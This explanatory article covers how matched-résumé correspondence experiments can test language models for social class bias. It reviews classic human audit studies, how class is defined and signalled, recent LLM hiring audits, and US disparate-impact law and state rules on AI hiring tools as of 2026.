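# Testing language models for social class bias with matched-résumé experiments

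## What a correspondence study is and what social class means

A correspondence study is an experiment that tests how someone judges people from written material. The researcher sends out applications that match in every relevant respect except one signal about the applicant, such as a name that suggests a particular race, and compares the replies. The researcher assigns the signal at random, so a difference in replies larger than chance would produce is an effect of the signal. Social scientists have used the method for more than fifty years to measure discrimination by employers and landlords. More recently, they have applied it to large language models, text-generating AI systems that some companies now use to summarise and screen job applications. Much of that work concerns race and gender. The same design can show whether a model treats people differently by social class, but class raises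 its own difficulties, the first of which is how to define it.

### From paired testers to letters

People who discriminate seldom admit it to an interviewer. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, gives this as the main reason researchers test behaviour instead of asking about it. Comparing the wages or jobs of different groups has another weakness, because employers see more of an applicant than any survey records. Two workers who look alike in the data may have looked quite different to an employer.

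The first tests used people rather than written applications. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) traces the earliest published housing tests to a civil rights committee in Manhattan, which visited 27 firms in November 1953 and March 1954. A Black tester asked a broker about apartments of a given type, then left, and a white tester went to the same office with the same request. The committee found discrimination in 22 of the 27 cases. In 1977 the US housing department directed the first nationwide study of this kind. British sociologists had already applied the method to hiring. According to *Field Experiments of Discrimination in the Market Place* (Riach and Rich, 2002), W. W. Daniel's team sent out matched professional actors in the late 1960s, on the theory that a good actor can be more convincing in a role than someone who really holds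 it.

Two testers are never exactly alike, whether or not they are actors. Researchers matched testers on height, age, dialect and dress and trained them for days, but critics still objected that nobody could show how well they were matched. Testers who knew the purpose of the study might also unintentionally behave in a way that produced the expected result.

A correspondence study uses written applications instead of in-person testers. In 1969 Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke answered British job advertisements with matched pairs of written applications. Because an employer would notice identical letters, researchers who use this technique write the two letters in different styles and alternate the styles between the groups, while keeping qualifications and experience equivalent. Oh and Yinger point out that a written inquiry measures only the first response, while a tester in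 the room also sees what the agent offers and how.

### The Boston and Chicago experiment

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the best-known study of this type. Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced schools and employers so that Boston résumés could be used in Chicago and vice versa. They sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality before assigning names. Using Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, they chose the names whose frequency differed most by race. They then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each name and dropped those that respondents did not associate with the expected race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, for example, because many people do not perceive them as distinctively Black names, although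 birth records show that they are.

The researchers usually sent four résumés to each advertiser, two of higher and two of lower quality, and randomly chose one at each quality level to carry a Black-sounding name. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, or about one in ten, compared with 6.45 percent, or about one in fifteen, for those with Black-sounding names. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name increased the callback rate as much as eight additional years of experience would.

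Randomisation justifies a causal interpretation of the results. The same résumé was sent sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so all other features of the résumés, including unrecorded ones, balanced out between the groups on average. The method takes a lot of effort with human subjects. In 83 percent of the advertisements, no applicant heard back, so those cases can't be used to tell which name the employer preferred. Samples have grown as a result. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) describes an audit that sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 postings, still four per advertisement.

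### Why the design suits language models

An employer who has already read an application cannot judge it afresh, so studies of employers compare averages over applications that differ in many small ways. A language model with any memory feature turned off retains nothing from one request to the next, so an auditor can submit the same text twice and change only one item. In a test for class bias, the text that stays fixed is the base profile, and two versions of it that differ only in the class signal form a matched pair.

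Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job postings, changing only the name within each pair. They asked fourteen models to answer in one word whether to call each candidate back, and set sampling randomness to zero so that chance variation in wording would not affect the comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94 percent of pairs. It advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen later models showed either no clear gap or a gap in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. A finding about one model may therefore not hold for its successor, but the test is easy to repeat.

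Testing a language model also doesn't require deceiving employers. Field experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and researchers can do little about that beyond declining interviews promptly.

The same convenience has a drawback, since there is often no real vacancy. Riach and Rich dismissed two American studies that had posted unsolicited CVs to companies because, they argued, no job was on offer and so the studies did not test a hiring decision. A similar objection applies to an audit in which the model only plays a hiring manager, following instructions written by the researcher. Small choices in those instructions can change the results substantially. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name.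 None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but the choice between rating and ranking candidates produced effects comparable in size to the demographic ones.

### What a gap leaves open

A correspondence study can show that the signal changed the output, but not why. Economists have two main explanations for discrimination by employers. One is that the employer dislikes a group, or has to please customers or staff who do. The other is that the employer uses group membership as a stand-in for skills that the résumé does not show. Both predict a gap in callbacks, so Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for other patterns that might distinguish them. Neither explanation easily fitted both of the patterns they found. A better résumé raised callbacks by 2.29 percentage points for white names but only 0.51 points for Black names, and the racial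 gap was much the same across occupations.

We are similarly unsure what causes a gap in a language model's responses, though the possible causes are different. The gap might come from the text the model learned from, or from later training in which developers try to make its answers acceptable. Gao and colleagues think changes in that later training explain the reversal they found. Their data are consistent with this, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training.

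It is also unclear whether employers were reacting to race or to social class. They may have associated certain names with poverty and hardly reacted to race at all. To test this, Bertrand and Mullainathan checked how many mothers of children with each name had finished high school. For the white women's names in the experiment, the average was 91.7 percent, compared with 83.9 percent for all white girls born in Massachusetts in the period. For the Black women's names, it was 61.0 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for all Black girls. The gap in mothers' education was therefore about 31 percentage points for the chosen names and about 14 in the population, so the names exaggerated the difference in background between the groups.

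If class drove the result, names whose bearers tend to have better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each group of race and sex. The correlation was negative in all four groups, and Black applicants gained no more than white ones from a better address. The researchers concluded that they had little evidence for the class explanation. That seems fair, but the test was weak. It used at most nine names per group, none of the correlations was statistically significant, and employers' assumptions about people with a given name may not match their mothers' actual education. Anyone testing for class bias has the reverse problem of finding class signals that don't also signal race.

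A finding of no difference also has limits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applicants. An experiment that varied names would correctly find that they have no effect, but other parts of the application could still reveal an applicant's group. Many parts can signal social class, including schools, addresses, hobbies and summer jobs.

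### Social class: where a person comes from and where they are now

Scholars disagree on how to define social class. Some define it by who owns and controls productive assets, and others treat it as a culture that people absorb from those around them. Weißflog, Grigoryan and Hofmann (2026), in *Social judgments at the intersection of class and gender across cultures*, identify a shared idea that class and socioeconomic status both describe positions in society that give people different access to economic, social and cultural resources.

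*Studying Socioeconomic Status* (Antonoplis, 2022) reviewed 152 psychology articles from two decades and found that 79.6 percent gave no theoretical definition of socioeconomic status, while the studies in them used 147 different measurement procedures. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. In the 2016 US presidential election, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump and those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton, so "higher status" predicted either vote depending on the measure. An audit that reports "class bias" without saying which component of class it tested can mislead in the same way.

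When testing a model, the most important distinction is between a person's current position and the one they grew up in. Socioeconomic status (SES) is a person's or household's current position by income, education and occupation. Antonoplis specifies that it concerns what somebody has when it is measured. Class origin is the position, by the same measures, of the family a person grew up in. British official statistics call this socio-economic background, which the Government Statistical Service's *Socio-economic background harmonised standard* defines as the "social and economic circumstances that an individual has come from". The main question in the Social Mobility Commission's *Simplifying how employers measure socio-economic background* (2020) asks for the occupation of the household's main earner when the respondent was about 14, and the answers are sorted into professional, intermediate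 and lower backgrounds. For example, a solicitor whose father drove a lorry has high SES and a lower class origin.

In hiring and admissions, it is usually better to vary class origin, because an applicant's own education and work history are also their qualifications. In advice or medical care, current income may be the better choice. Income affects what a client or patient can afford, so the test is whether the model only adjusts for that or also treats the person less seriously.

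Social class has an economic component (income and wealth), an educational one (schooling and qualifications, including those of the parents) and a cultural one (tastes, manners, leisure and ways of speaking). Each has different markers. The Social Mobility Commission treats a fee-paying school as a marker of extreme advantage and free school meals as a marker of extreme disadvantage. It prefers to ask about parental occupation because the answers cover the whole range of class backgrounds. Weißflog and colleagues note that education, income and occupation correlate only moderately, and that each may separately influence how others see a person.

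### Why class is harder to signal than gender

Most readers can tell a person's gender from a first name or a pronoun. When Gaebler and colleagues asked models to identify the race and gender of fictional applicants, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time in most cases. No single word identifies class as clearly, partly because there is no agreed list of classes. Even the British occupational scale comes in versions with eight, five and three classes.

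Class is also a matter of degree, so the size of a measured gap depends on how far apart the auditor places the two applicants. A large gap in how a model treats a surgeon's child and a cleaner's child would not show how it treats the children of teachers and clerks.

Readers infer class from several résumé items together, each of which is ambiguous alone. The Social Mobility Commission warns that a pupil at a fee-paying school may have had a bursary and that a privileged child may attend a state school. Similarly, an applicant who lists sailing may have learned on a family yacht or at a council-run youth club. Listing sailing with a boarding school and an unpaid gallery internship leaves less doubt about class, but it also gives the reader more information about the applicant's experience, which may affect the decision for reasons unrelated to class.

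In the Antonoplis review, education, income and occupation made up two thirds of the indicators that researchers used, while names, clothing, extracurricular activities and similar markers made up under 3 percent. A job application rarely mentions the parents' income or occupation, but it does include a name and often some activities, so an auditor of class origin has to rely on the markers that researchers have used least. These markers are also not interchangeable. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same demographic group led to different average outcomes, even though it studied race and gender, where the categories are comparatively clear.

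### Association and treatment

If a model is asked about the background of an applicant who plays polo and guesses that the family is probably rich, it is making an association. The association may be accurate, or it may be a crude stereotype and therefore biased, but the guess alone does not harm the applicant. Biased treatment occurs when the model scores, advises or describes the polo player differently from an otherwise identical applicant who plays football. A model can make the association and still score both applicants alike, and a model that declines to guess anyone's background can still score them differently.

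Gaebler and colleagues measured recognition and scoring separately, asking the models in one request to identify the applicant's group and in another to give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models recognised the groups well, and they generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to white ones. Evidently, an auditor cannot tell from a model's ability to recognise a group whether its scores will favour that group, disfavour it or do neither.

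A class audit needs to measure both how the model scores matched résumés and what it infers from the class cues in them. For example, if only one résumé lists polo and the model doesn't associate polo with wealth, equal scores are no evidence that it ignores class. Unequal scores may also have nothing to do with class if the model associates polo mainly with athletic discipline.

A model can also treat applicants differently before it scores them. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) separated the factual content of model-written résumé summaries from their evaluative wording. The instability linked to applicants' names arose mainly in the wording, and it carried over into models' later hiring judgements. A recruiter who reads only the summary could be influenced by the same slant, even if the model has not ranked anyone.

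## What résumé experiments on human employers found about class

Few résumé experiments have tested human employers for class bias compared with race bias, and two American ones differed in their findings about which applicants class affects. At elite law firms, signs of a privileged background helped men and had no clear effect for women. In ordinary sales and office jobs, such signs made no measurable difference for men and may have helped some women.

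### Elite law firms

Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, sent one résumé to each of 316 law offices in the United States. The qualifications were the same on every résumé, but the first name was either James or Julia, and the surname and four other items suggested either a rich family or a modest one. The higher-class applicant was named Cabot, after an old Boston dynasty, sailed for a college team, and listed polo and classical music as interests. The lower-class applicant was named Clark, was on the track and field team, played pick-up soccer, liked country music, and had mentored college students whose parents did not go to college.

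Employers reacted to all five items at once, so the experiment can't show whether the surname, the polo or the mentoring mattered most. Employers can also infer more than class from some of the items. Mentoring first-generation students, for example, might suggest public spirit as well as a modest background.

The 316 applications produced only 22 interview invitations. ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?* gives the count for each type of applicant:

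| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-class résumé | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Lower-class résumé | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 8 | 22 |

Each version went to about 80 offices. The higher-class man got an interview at about 16 percent of them, and none of the other three applicants got one at more than about 6 percent. With men and women combined, applicants with the higher-class résumé were nearly three times as likely to get an interview. That figure greatly understates the effect for men and hides the fact that women did slightly worse with the higher-class résumé.

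The counts are small, but if class made no difference to the men, a split as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur by chance about once in 550 experiments, so that result is hard to dismiss. The women's figures are much less informative, because the two women would have tied if one invitation had gone to Julia Cabot instead of Julia Clark. According to HuffPost's *Well-Off White Men Are 3 Times More Likely Than Women To Get Job Interviews*, the researchers said that the differences between the two women and the lower-class man were not statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that a higher-class background helped men at these firms, but it doesn't show whether it helped or harmed women.

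To find out why employers responded as they did, Rivera and Tilcsik asked 210 lawyers to evaluate the applicants. The lawyers tended to see higher-class applicants as a better fit for the culture of a high-status firm. This raised their overall evaluation of higher-class men but not of higher-class women, whom they also suspected of being less committed to a demanding full-time career. Rivera and Tilcsik conclude that this "commitment penalty" offset the advantage of class for women. Their account fits the pattern of invitations, though lawyers may judge applicants differently in a survey than when they have a real position to fill.

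### Ordinary jobs

Elite law firms may care more about class than most employers do. Thomas (2018), in *The Labor Market Value of Taste*, looked for the same bias in customer service, sales, administrative and clerical jobs. Over five months, Thomas sent 2,096 résumés to 1,048 openings in four US cities. Each employer received two résumés a day apart, in random order, one suggesting highbrow tastes and the other lowbrow ones. The two applicants were the same sex, so class was compared within employers and gender between employers.

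The tastes appeared in the lower part of the résumé, among student clubs and personal interests. The highbrow applicant had belonged to a classical music club and a tennis league, and enjoyed jazz festivals and gourmet cooking. The lowbrow applicant had belonged to a country music club and a bowling league, and enjoyed bluegrass concerts and barbecuing. Thomas chose tastes that people associate mainly with white Americans, which made it less likely that the two résumés would suggest different races. Both applicants had a degree from a small, unselective liberal arts college and about two years' experience as an office assistant.

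These signals are weaker than the surname Cabot combined with an interest in polo. In a manipulation check, a separate test of whether readers take a signal to mean class, Thomas showed one résumé each to 401 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They placed both kinds of applicant in the middle class, with the highbrow one closer to the upper-middle class and the lowbrow one in the lower-middle. The degree presumably kept people from placing either applicant much lower. The experiment therefore tested a fairly small difference in perceived class, and it doesn't show how the same employers would treat someone they took to be poor.

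On average, taste made almost no difference. Highbrow interests raised the callback rate by about 1 percentage point for women and lowered it by about 1 point for men, and neither change was statistically significant. But Thomas had predicted a larger effect for women in customer-facing jobs, because employers expect more polish from them. Across 324 openings for these jobs, women with highbrow tastes received callbacks from 16.36 percent (about 53), compared with 13.27 percent (about 43) for women with lowbrow tastes.

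The evidence for this gap is weak. The gap is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. Thomas tested four groups, men and women in jobs with and without much customer contact. Even if taste had no effect on anyone, at least one of four tests would be significant at the 10 percent level about a third of the time.

There are also reasons not to dismiss the result. Thomas based the prediction on earlier research, and the result was stronger for formal interview requests, where a gap of about 3 points passed the 5 percent threshold. If the gap is real, a woman with highbrow tastes would need to send about six applications to get one response, and a woman with lowbrow tastes about eight, by Thomas's calculation. Thomas still describes the effect as much smaller than the effects of race in comparable experiments.

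### Respected but less liked

Thomas then asked 1,428 hiring managers to evaluate the same résumés for an entry-level hotel job as either a customer service representative or an accounting clerk. On five-point scales, they rated highbrow applicants 0.15 points higher for polish and 0.05 points higher for competence, but 0.06 points lower for warmth. Overall, they were 0.05 points more willing to recommend the highbrow applicant for an interview.

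Thomas also estimated that if managers saw both applicants as equally polished, their preference would reverse and they would slightly favour the lowbrow applicant, largely because they expected that person to be warmer. The same hobby can therefore improve an employer's opinion of an applicant in one respect and worsen it in another. Callbacks reflect only the net effect, which may be close to zero. These estimates are uncertain because the differences in ratings are tiny. Managers who thought an applicant polished also nearly always thought the applicant competent, so it is hard to tell which opinion mattered more.

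The reaction also depended on the reader. Managers who liked bowling, bluegrass and barbecue themselves rated highbrow applicants as less warm. Highbrow tastes also seemed to help less in the South, though that difference was not statistically significant. Country music is popular there and may be a weaker sign of class, so the same tastes could plausibly signal different things to employers in different regions.

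The survey does not explain why taste mattered only for women in the field experiment, because the managers preferred highbrow men about as much as highbrow women. Thomas suggests that employers who say they prefer highbrow men may still be willing to interview lowbrow ones. The gender difference in callbacks may also have been partly chance.

### Why the American experiments disagree

Thomas suggests that the two experiments found opposite gender patterns because the jobs differ. Men may dominate the applicant pool at law firms, so employers may use class to choose among them. Employers may also hold women in demanding careers like law to a higher standard of commitment, and doubts about a woman's commitment may outweigh any advantage of her class. In customer service and sales, employers may instead pay more attention to whether a woman seems polished.

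This is plausible, but the law firm applicants also had much stronger class signals and much better qualifications. Rivera and Tilcsik found no significant effect of class on how competent lawyers thought an applicant was, while Thomas did find one among hiring managers. Thomas attributes the difference to the law firm résumés, which were so impressive that they left little doubt about anyone's ability. If so, an experiment that uses only outstanding applicants could miss a bias that affects average ones. Neither experiment sent the same résumés to both kinds of employer, so we can't separate the effect of the job from that of the signals or the qualifications.

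### Evidence from Britain

The British evidence also suggests that the effect of class depends on what else employers know about an applicant. Thomas reports that in Jackson's 2009 field experiment on professional and managerial jobs, certain combinations of typically upper-class traits brought more callbacks, but employers did not consistently favour such traits. This is weaker evidence than a consistent preference would be, because when a study tests several combinations, some are likely to do better by chance.

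Zamberlan, Gioachin and Barbieri (2024), in *Hiring intentions at the intersection of gender, parenthood, and social status*, asked more than 2,500 people in Britain with recruiting experience to rate fictitious candidates for various jobs. The researchers varied the candidates' gender, parenthood and social status, using names and lifestyle to signal status. Participants generally preferred high-status candidates, though the size of the advantage depended on how the profile signalled status. They also rated mothers lower than other candidates, but high status reduced this penalty by up to almost half.

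This appears to conflict with the commitment penalty at American law firms, where a privileged background seemed to make employers doubt a woman's dedication. Zamberlan and colleagues suggest that one reason status might help mothers in particular is that recruiters may expect higher-status mothers to have better means of combining work and family. An employer who knows that a candidate has children may worry less about childcare if she has money. When a résumé has no mention of children, the same background might suggest a woman who could afford to stop working. That would reconcile the two findings, but neither study tested it. The British participants were also rating imaginary candidates, and Thomas's research shows that such ratings can differ from what employers do.

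### Surnames and addresses

Both American class experiments relied mainly on leisure interests to signal class, while a much larger experiment in Chile used surnames and home addresses. Bravo, Sanhueza and Urzúa (2007), in *An Experimental Study About Labor Market Discrimination*, sent 11,016 CVs in response to 1,377 job advertisements in a Santiago newspaper. Each advertiser received eight CVs, one for every combination of male or female, upper- or lower-class surname, and rich or poor municipality. The jobs ranged from unskilled work to the professions.

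The researchers sampled names from the alumni register of a university economics faculty and asked students to sort them by social class. They used only the names the students considered upper or lower class. For addresses, they chose five of the richest municipalities in the Santiago area and fifteen poor ones, and left out those in between. They kept education and experience equivalent within each set of eight.

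Applicants with upper-class surnames received callbacks 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for those with lower-class surnames. The rates for rich and poor municipalities were 15.1 and 14.4 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Bravo and colleagues called the results surprising because surveys show that Chileans regard their society as discriminatory.

Based on a rough calculation from the callback counts, the true surname gap is probably between half a percentage point in favour of lower-class names and about two points in favour of upper-class ones. A gap as large as the 3.2 points between white- and Black-sounding names in Boston and Chicago is therefore unlikely, but a bias of about one point is quite possible.

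The quality of the CVs may have hidden some bias. The researchers made every applicant highly competitive, and the university-educated ones had all attended the Universidad de Chile. They point out that an employer who saw a lower-class surname on such a CV might have assumed that anyone who had got so far from a poor start must be unusually able. That assumption would favour the lower-class applicant and could have offset prejudice against them, so employers may have responded to class even though callback rates were nearly equal.

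Newspaper advertisements do not cover the whole labour market either. Bravo and colleagues note anecdotal evidence that Chilean professionals often find work through social contacts, and that recruitment firms look for people with particular surnames who attended exclusive private schools. If that is right, the employers who care most about class may rarely advertise. The experiment also ended at the callback, so it could not detect bias in interviews or salary offers.

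The results for addresses were different in the United States, where Bertrand and Mullainathan's Boston and Chicago experiment found that applicants from better neighbourhoods received more callbacks. Employers may have preferred people of higher class, but they could also have had practical reasons, such as a shorter commute. Address is therefore an uncertain signal of class even where it clearly affects the outcome.

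### Choosing the comparisons in advance

No single number can describe the effect of class on hiring. The best-supported finding is the large advantage for higher-class men at American law firms. But it comes from one profession, one set of signals and exceptionally well-qualified applicants, so it gives little reason to expect the same gap among sales assistants in Ohio or accountants in Santiago. The near-zero averages in ordinary American jobs and in Chile don't show that employers there ignored class, because opposite reactions may have cancelled each other out.

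Anyone testing a language model for class bias should therefore compare higher- and lower-class applicants separately for men and women, using more than one kind of job and more than one kind of class signal. They should choose these comparisons before seeing the results, because anyone who searches enough subgroups afterwards will almost certainly find a gap by chance.

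## Which class disparities the law forbids

The same class gap in a model's decisions can be illegal in one place and legal in another. Quebec and France forbid some forms of class discrimination by private employers. Neither US federal law nor British law has such a ban, so a class gap in either country usually breaks the law only if it also disadvantages a legally protected group, such as women or Black applicants. The American rules were still changing in December 2026.

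### Class in American federal law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws add age and disability, but none adds class, income or family background. An employer who rejected every applicant whose parents had not gone to college would not break federal law by that alone. Public bodies have nearly as much freedom, because in *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973) the Supreme Court declined to treat wealth as it treats race under the Constitution. Lending is a partial exception, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance.

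Title VII covers two kinds of discrimination. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins defines disparate treatment as intentionally treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact arises when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others, and it can be unlawful even if unintended.

A class gap can occasionally amount to disparate treatment. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), an employer hired men with small children but refused women with small children, and the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not allow separate hiring policies for women and men. By the same reasoning, a model that favored privileged backgrounds in men but not in women, as the law firms in Rivera and Tilcsik's experiment did, would be open to a claim of sex discrimination, whereas one that marked down lower-class men and women equally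 would not.

Most class gaps could violate Title VII only through disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised that theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school education, a common marker of class, or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. A white applicant rejected for lacking a diploma could not have brought the same claim.

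Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how a claim proceeds. The person suing must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that would reduce the impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

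If a model favours applicants who list tennis or sailing, and Black applicants list them less often than white applicants, the person suing would have to show that this preference lowers the selection rate for Black applicants. The employer might reply that such tastes indicate polish, and Thomas found that hiring managers do infer polish from them. The obvious alternative would then be a version of the tool that ignored hobbies and picked equally good staff.

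### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, and a ratio below four fifths (0.8) is a warning sign. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, add the usual second condition that the gap must be statistically significant (at least 1.96 standard errors wide).

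For example, suppose a model recommends 100 of 200 white applicants and 30 of 80 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50 and 37.5 percent, so the ratio is 37.5 ÷ 50 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. For the significance test, the pooled selection rate is 130 ÷ 280, or 46.4 percent, and the standard error of the gap is √(0.464 × 0.536 × (1/200 + 1/80)) = 0.066. The gap of 0.125 is about 1.89 standard errors, just short of the threshold. With twice as many applicants and the same rates, the gap would be 2.68 standard errors, and the model would meet both conditions for adverse impact.

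Regulators can depart from the 0.8 figure. The guidelines allow them to act on smaller differences that are significant and to disregard larger ones that rest on small numbers. The same gap in percentage points also gives a ratio closer to 1 when a tool selects a larger share of people. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callback rates of 6.45 and 9.65 percent give a ratio of 0.67. Rates of 46.8 and 50 percent would have the same gap but a ratio of 0.94.

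Employers calculate the ratio by race, sex and ethnic group, but they don't have to calculate it by class. An auditor can still estimate how large a class gap would have to be to push the racial ratio below four-fifths. Suppose 70 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants have higher-class signals on their résumés, and the model is affected by those signals but not by race. If it recommends 60 percent of higher-class applicants and 40 percent of lower-class ones, it will recommend 54 percent of white applicants and 46 percent of Black applicants. The ratio between the classes is 0.67, but the ratio between the races is 0.85, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule despite quite a large class bias. If the model recommends only 20 percent of lower-class applicants, the racial ratio falls to 0.67 (32 ÷ 48) and the tool fails.

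### Gaps that disappear in the average

Whether a tool passes can also depend on which decisions are counted together. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database.

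Across all positions together, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had also found no problem. Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately and corrected for the number of tests. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62 percent of positions, which received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants. They also found adverse impact against Asian applicants in 5.32 percent of positions, which received 14.74 percent of all applications from Asian applicants.

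The researchers' Stanford HAI article, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives an example of how this can happen. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out in the average. Bommasani and colleagues argue for using position-by-position figures because American guidelines assess discrimination job by job. That seems correct, since a rejected finance applicant gains nothing when the tool recommends other applicants for warehouse jobs.

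The results do not prove that the tool broke the law. The researchers did not test whether the games predict job performance, and employers could argue that they do. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported it, so they think the true total is probably higher. They had no data on class, and the tool did not read résumés. Even so, anyone who audits a language model for class bias should expect the same problem and report results for each job as well as the average.

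### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can change which cases federal agencies pursue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, announced in September 2025 that it would end disparate-impact investigations, as Representative Bobby Scott noted in a letter to its chair.

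Admissions and medical care come under a different law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. These include most universities and hospitals. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations, on the grounds that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination. A class gap in a university's admissions model is therefore now even harder to challenge by showing that it disadvantages Black applicants.

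The Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. It would treat background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores as presumptively job-related and limit liability to "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". Under that standard, an employer might well be able to defend a model's preference for polished hobbies. Husch Blackwell, another law firm, reports that former agency leaders responded that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a solo concurrence by Justice Scalia. The opinion guides the executive branch, but courts do not have to follow it.

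The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. Ogletree Deakins reports that the agency's 2026 regulatory agenda projected that a final rule would be issued in November and take effect in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. No report of a final rule seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026) reports that the commission voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening out applicants with criminal records.

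Disparate impact remains part of Title VII. Ogletree Deakins stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims, and that withdrawing the guidelines would also deprive employers of the standard method for proving that a test is job-related. Courts may keep using the four-fifths rule, but an auditor can no longer assume that a federal agency will act on it.

### State and city rules

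Some states and cities regulate hiring tools more strictly. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. A ZIP code is a strong indicator of class, but class is not a protected characteristic in Illinois. An employer whose model marked down applicants from poor areas would break the ZIP-code rule only if the ZIP code served as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. That may not be hard to argue in Chicago, where neighborhoods are highly segregated by race.

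New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity. The law does not require ratios by class and sets no pass mark. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers, which could hide the kind of gap they found. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers have discretion over whether it covers them.

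Since October 2025, California regulations have applied the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to automated decision systems. The Act does not list class either, but it covers disparate impact on the groups it lists. Under the regulations, whether and how thoroughly an employer tested its system for bias is relevant to a discrimination claim. An employer's audit can therefore strengthen its defence, or weaken it if the employer found a gap and did nothing.

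Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, which would have required users of AI systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on May 14 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The new law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). It applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, and the attorney general will enforce it (Seyfarth, *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Replacement Law*, 2026).

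The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, so it applies to most of the decisions a class audit might examine. But it creates no new right to sue. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* says that developers and users of this technology remain liable under the state's existing discrimination law, in proportion to their fault, but class is not a protected ground in that law.

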